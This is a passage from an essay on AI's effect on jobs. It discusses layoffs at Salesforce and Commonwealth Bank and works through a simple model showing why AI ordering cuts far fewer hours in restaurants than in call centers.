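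Support costs, however, had fallen by only 17% since the start of 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*. The software costs money, some of the staff cuts may have come too late to count fully, and the remaining staff may earn more. Salesforce also sells the AI it uses, so it has a reason to credit the product for a smaller team. Its later layoffs are poor evidence for or against AI displacement. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 133 cuts announced in August 2026 fell mostly on engineers and that the official filings did not mention AI.

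Commonwealth Bank has also kept automating since its mistake. Its retail bank uses an AI agent to direct customers to the right kind of help, and it plans to extend the agent to other parts of the business (iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*). Many of its 2026 job cuts were in technology rather than customer service, and the bank says more than 500 people whose roles it cut moved to other jobs there (Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026)).

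Offshoring makes such cuts hard to interpret. Australia's finance union estimates that more than 10,000 banking jobs have disappeared in two years, many because of offshoring or AI, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). The union accused Commonwealth Bank of readvertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied. Jobs that consist of talking to people remotely are easier both to automate and to move abroad, so a falling job count isn't enough to tell which happened.

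Much like the retailers that cut back self-checkout, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank brought back some workers and kept the automation. But chatbots had already taken over most of the routine work at Klarna, while self-checkout still handles only about a third of American grocery transactions.

### A model of restaurant hours

A simple model can show why the same software might have a small effect in a restaurant. The change in paid hours is roughly:

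net change = −(ordering share × orders moved × time truly saved) + (sales growth × labor that scales with sales) + new tasks

Suppose, for illustration, that taking orders uses 20% of a restaurant's paid hours and AI takes over 60% of orders. The restaurant saves only 70% of the time those orders used to take, because staff still have to help customers and fix mistakes. Paid hours would then fall by 8.4% (0.20 × 0.60 × 0.70).

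Now suppose sales rise by 5%, and four-fifths of labor has to grow with sales. That returns 4% of hours. New tasks, such as packing delivery orders, add another 2%. The net fall is 2.4%. (Applying the sales growth to the smaller number of hours left after automation would make it 2.7%.)

Changing one input at a time gives a range of results:

| Input | Starting value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
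|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering share of hours | 20% | 10%: +1.8% | 30%: −6.6% |
| Orders moved to AI | 60% | 30%: +1.8% | 90%: −6.6% |
| Time truly saved | 70% | 40%: +1.2% | 90%: −4.8% |
| Sales growth | 5% | 0%: −6.4% | 10%: +1.6% |
| Labor that scales with sales | 80% | 50%: −3.9% | 100%: −1.4% |
| New tasks | 2% | 0%: −4.4% | 4%: −0.4% |

Paid hours rise in some of these cases and fall in others, even though every value is plausible. So it is not surprising that researchers have found no clear effect of kiosks on restaurant jobs.

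Better AI would mostly change the share of orders that software can take. Raising that share from 60% to 100% would remove another 5.6% of hours. Raising the share of time actually saved from 70% to 100% would remove another 3.6%. Even if AI took every order and saved all of the time, the restaurant would lose 20% of its hours before accounting for sales growth and new tasks, and 14% after. Larger cuts would require machines that cook or clean.

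Sales growth matters almost as much, but better AI would affect it much less. At the starting values, sales have to rise by 8% to keep hours from falling. The restaurant tablets raised sales per check by about 1%, and if total sales grew by that much, hours would fall by a net 5.6%. In one German restaurant, kiosk orders were 13% larger. If 60% of orders grew that much, sales would rise by 7.8% and hours would hardly change. The second estimate probably overstates the hours added by extra sales, since a kitchen doesn't need many more hours to fill larger cups.

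### The same model in a call center

The result is much worse for workers if conversation takes up 90% of a call center's paid hours instead of 20%, with everything else unchanged. AI then removes 37.8% of hours, and the net fall is 31.8%. Customer contacts would have to grow by about 45% to keep hours steady. That isn't impossible for a young company, since Klarna's active users grew by 32% in a single year, but few banks or retailers grow that fast.

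A call center can also turn saved time into job cuts more easily than a restaurant can. If AI saves 8.4% of hours in a restaurant with ten people on shift, it saves less than one person's work, and someone has to staff the counter anyway. If it saves 37.8% of hours among 500 agents who answer the same queue, the company needs 189 fewer agents.

The kiosk record should therefore be a good guide to jobs in which conversation is a small part of mixed physical work, but not to jobs that consist of conversation and can be done anywhere. The table applies this reasoning to several jobs, and its entries are judgments, not measurements.

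| Job | What still needs a person on site | How well the kiosk record should fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food crew | Cooking, packing, handing over, cleaning | Well |
| Waiter | Carrying food, clearing tables, noticing problems | Well |
| Supermarket cashier | Age checks, returns, preventing theft | Fairly well, although online shopping can remove the whole visit |
| Hotel receptionist | Lost keys, safety, complaints at the desk | Fairly well at small hotels, where one person is already the minimum |
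| Phone order-taker at a central office | Nothing | Badly |
| Chat or call-center agent | Nothing, though difficult cases may need a person somewhere | Badly |

Call-center jobs that involve difficult cases, such as fraud or bereavement, will probably last longer than the model implies. Klarna's experience suggests that customers notice when nobody can help with a complicated problem. But experienced agents will hold those jobs, while newcomers usually learn on simpler requests such as password resets. That would fit the payroll data, in which the gap appears among the youngest workers.

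Workers who take drive-through orders fall between the two groups. The software that replaces them resembles a chatbot, so it could spread faster than kiosks did, although it hasn't so far at Taco Bell. Restaurants that install it will still need people to make the food and pass it through the window, so the hours it can cut at each restaurant are probably closer to what a kiosk can cut than to what a chatbot can.
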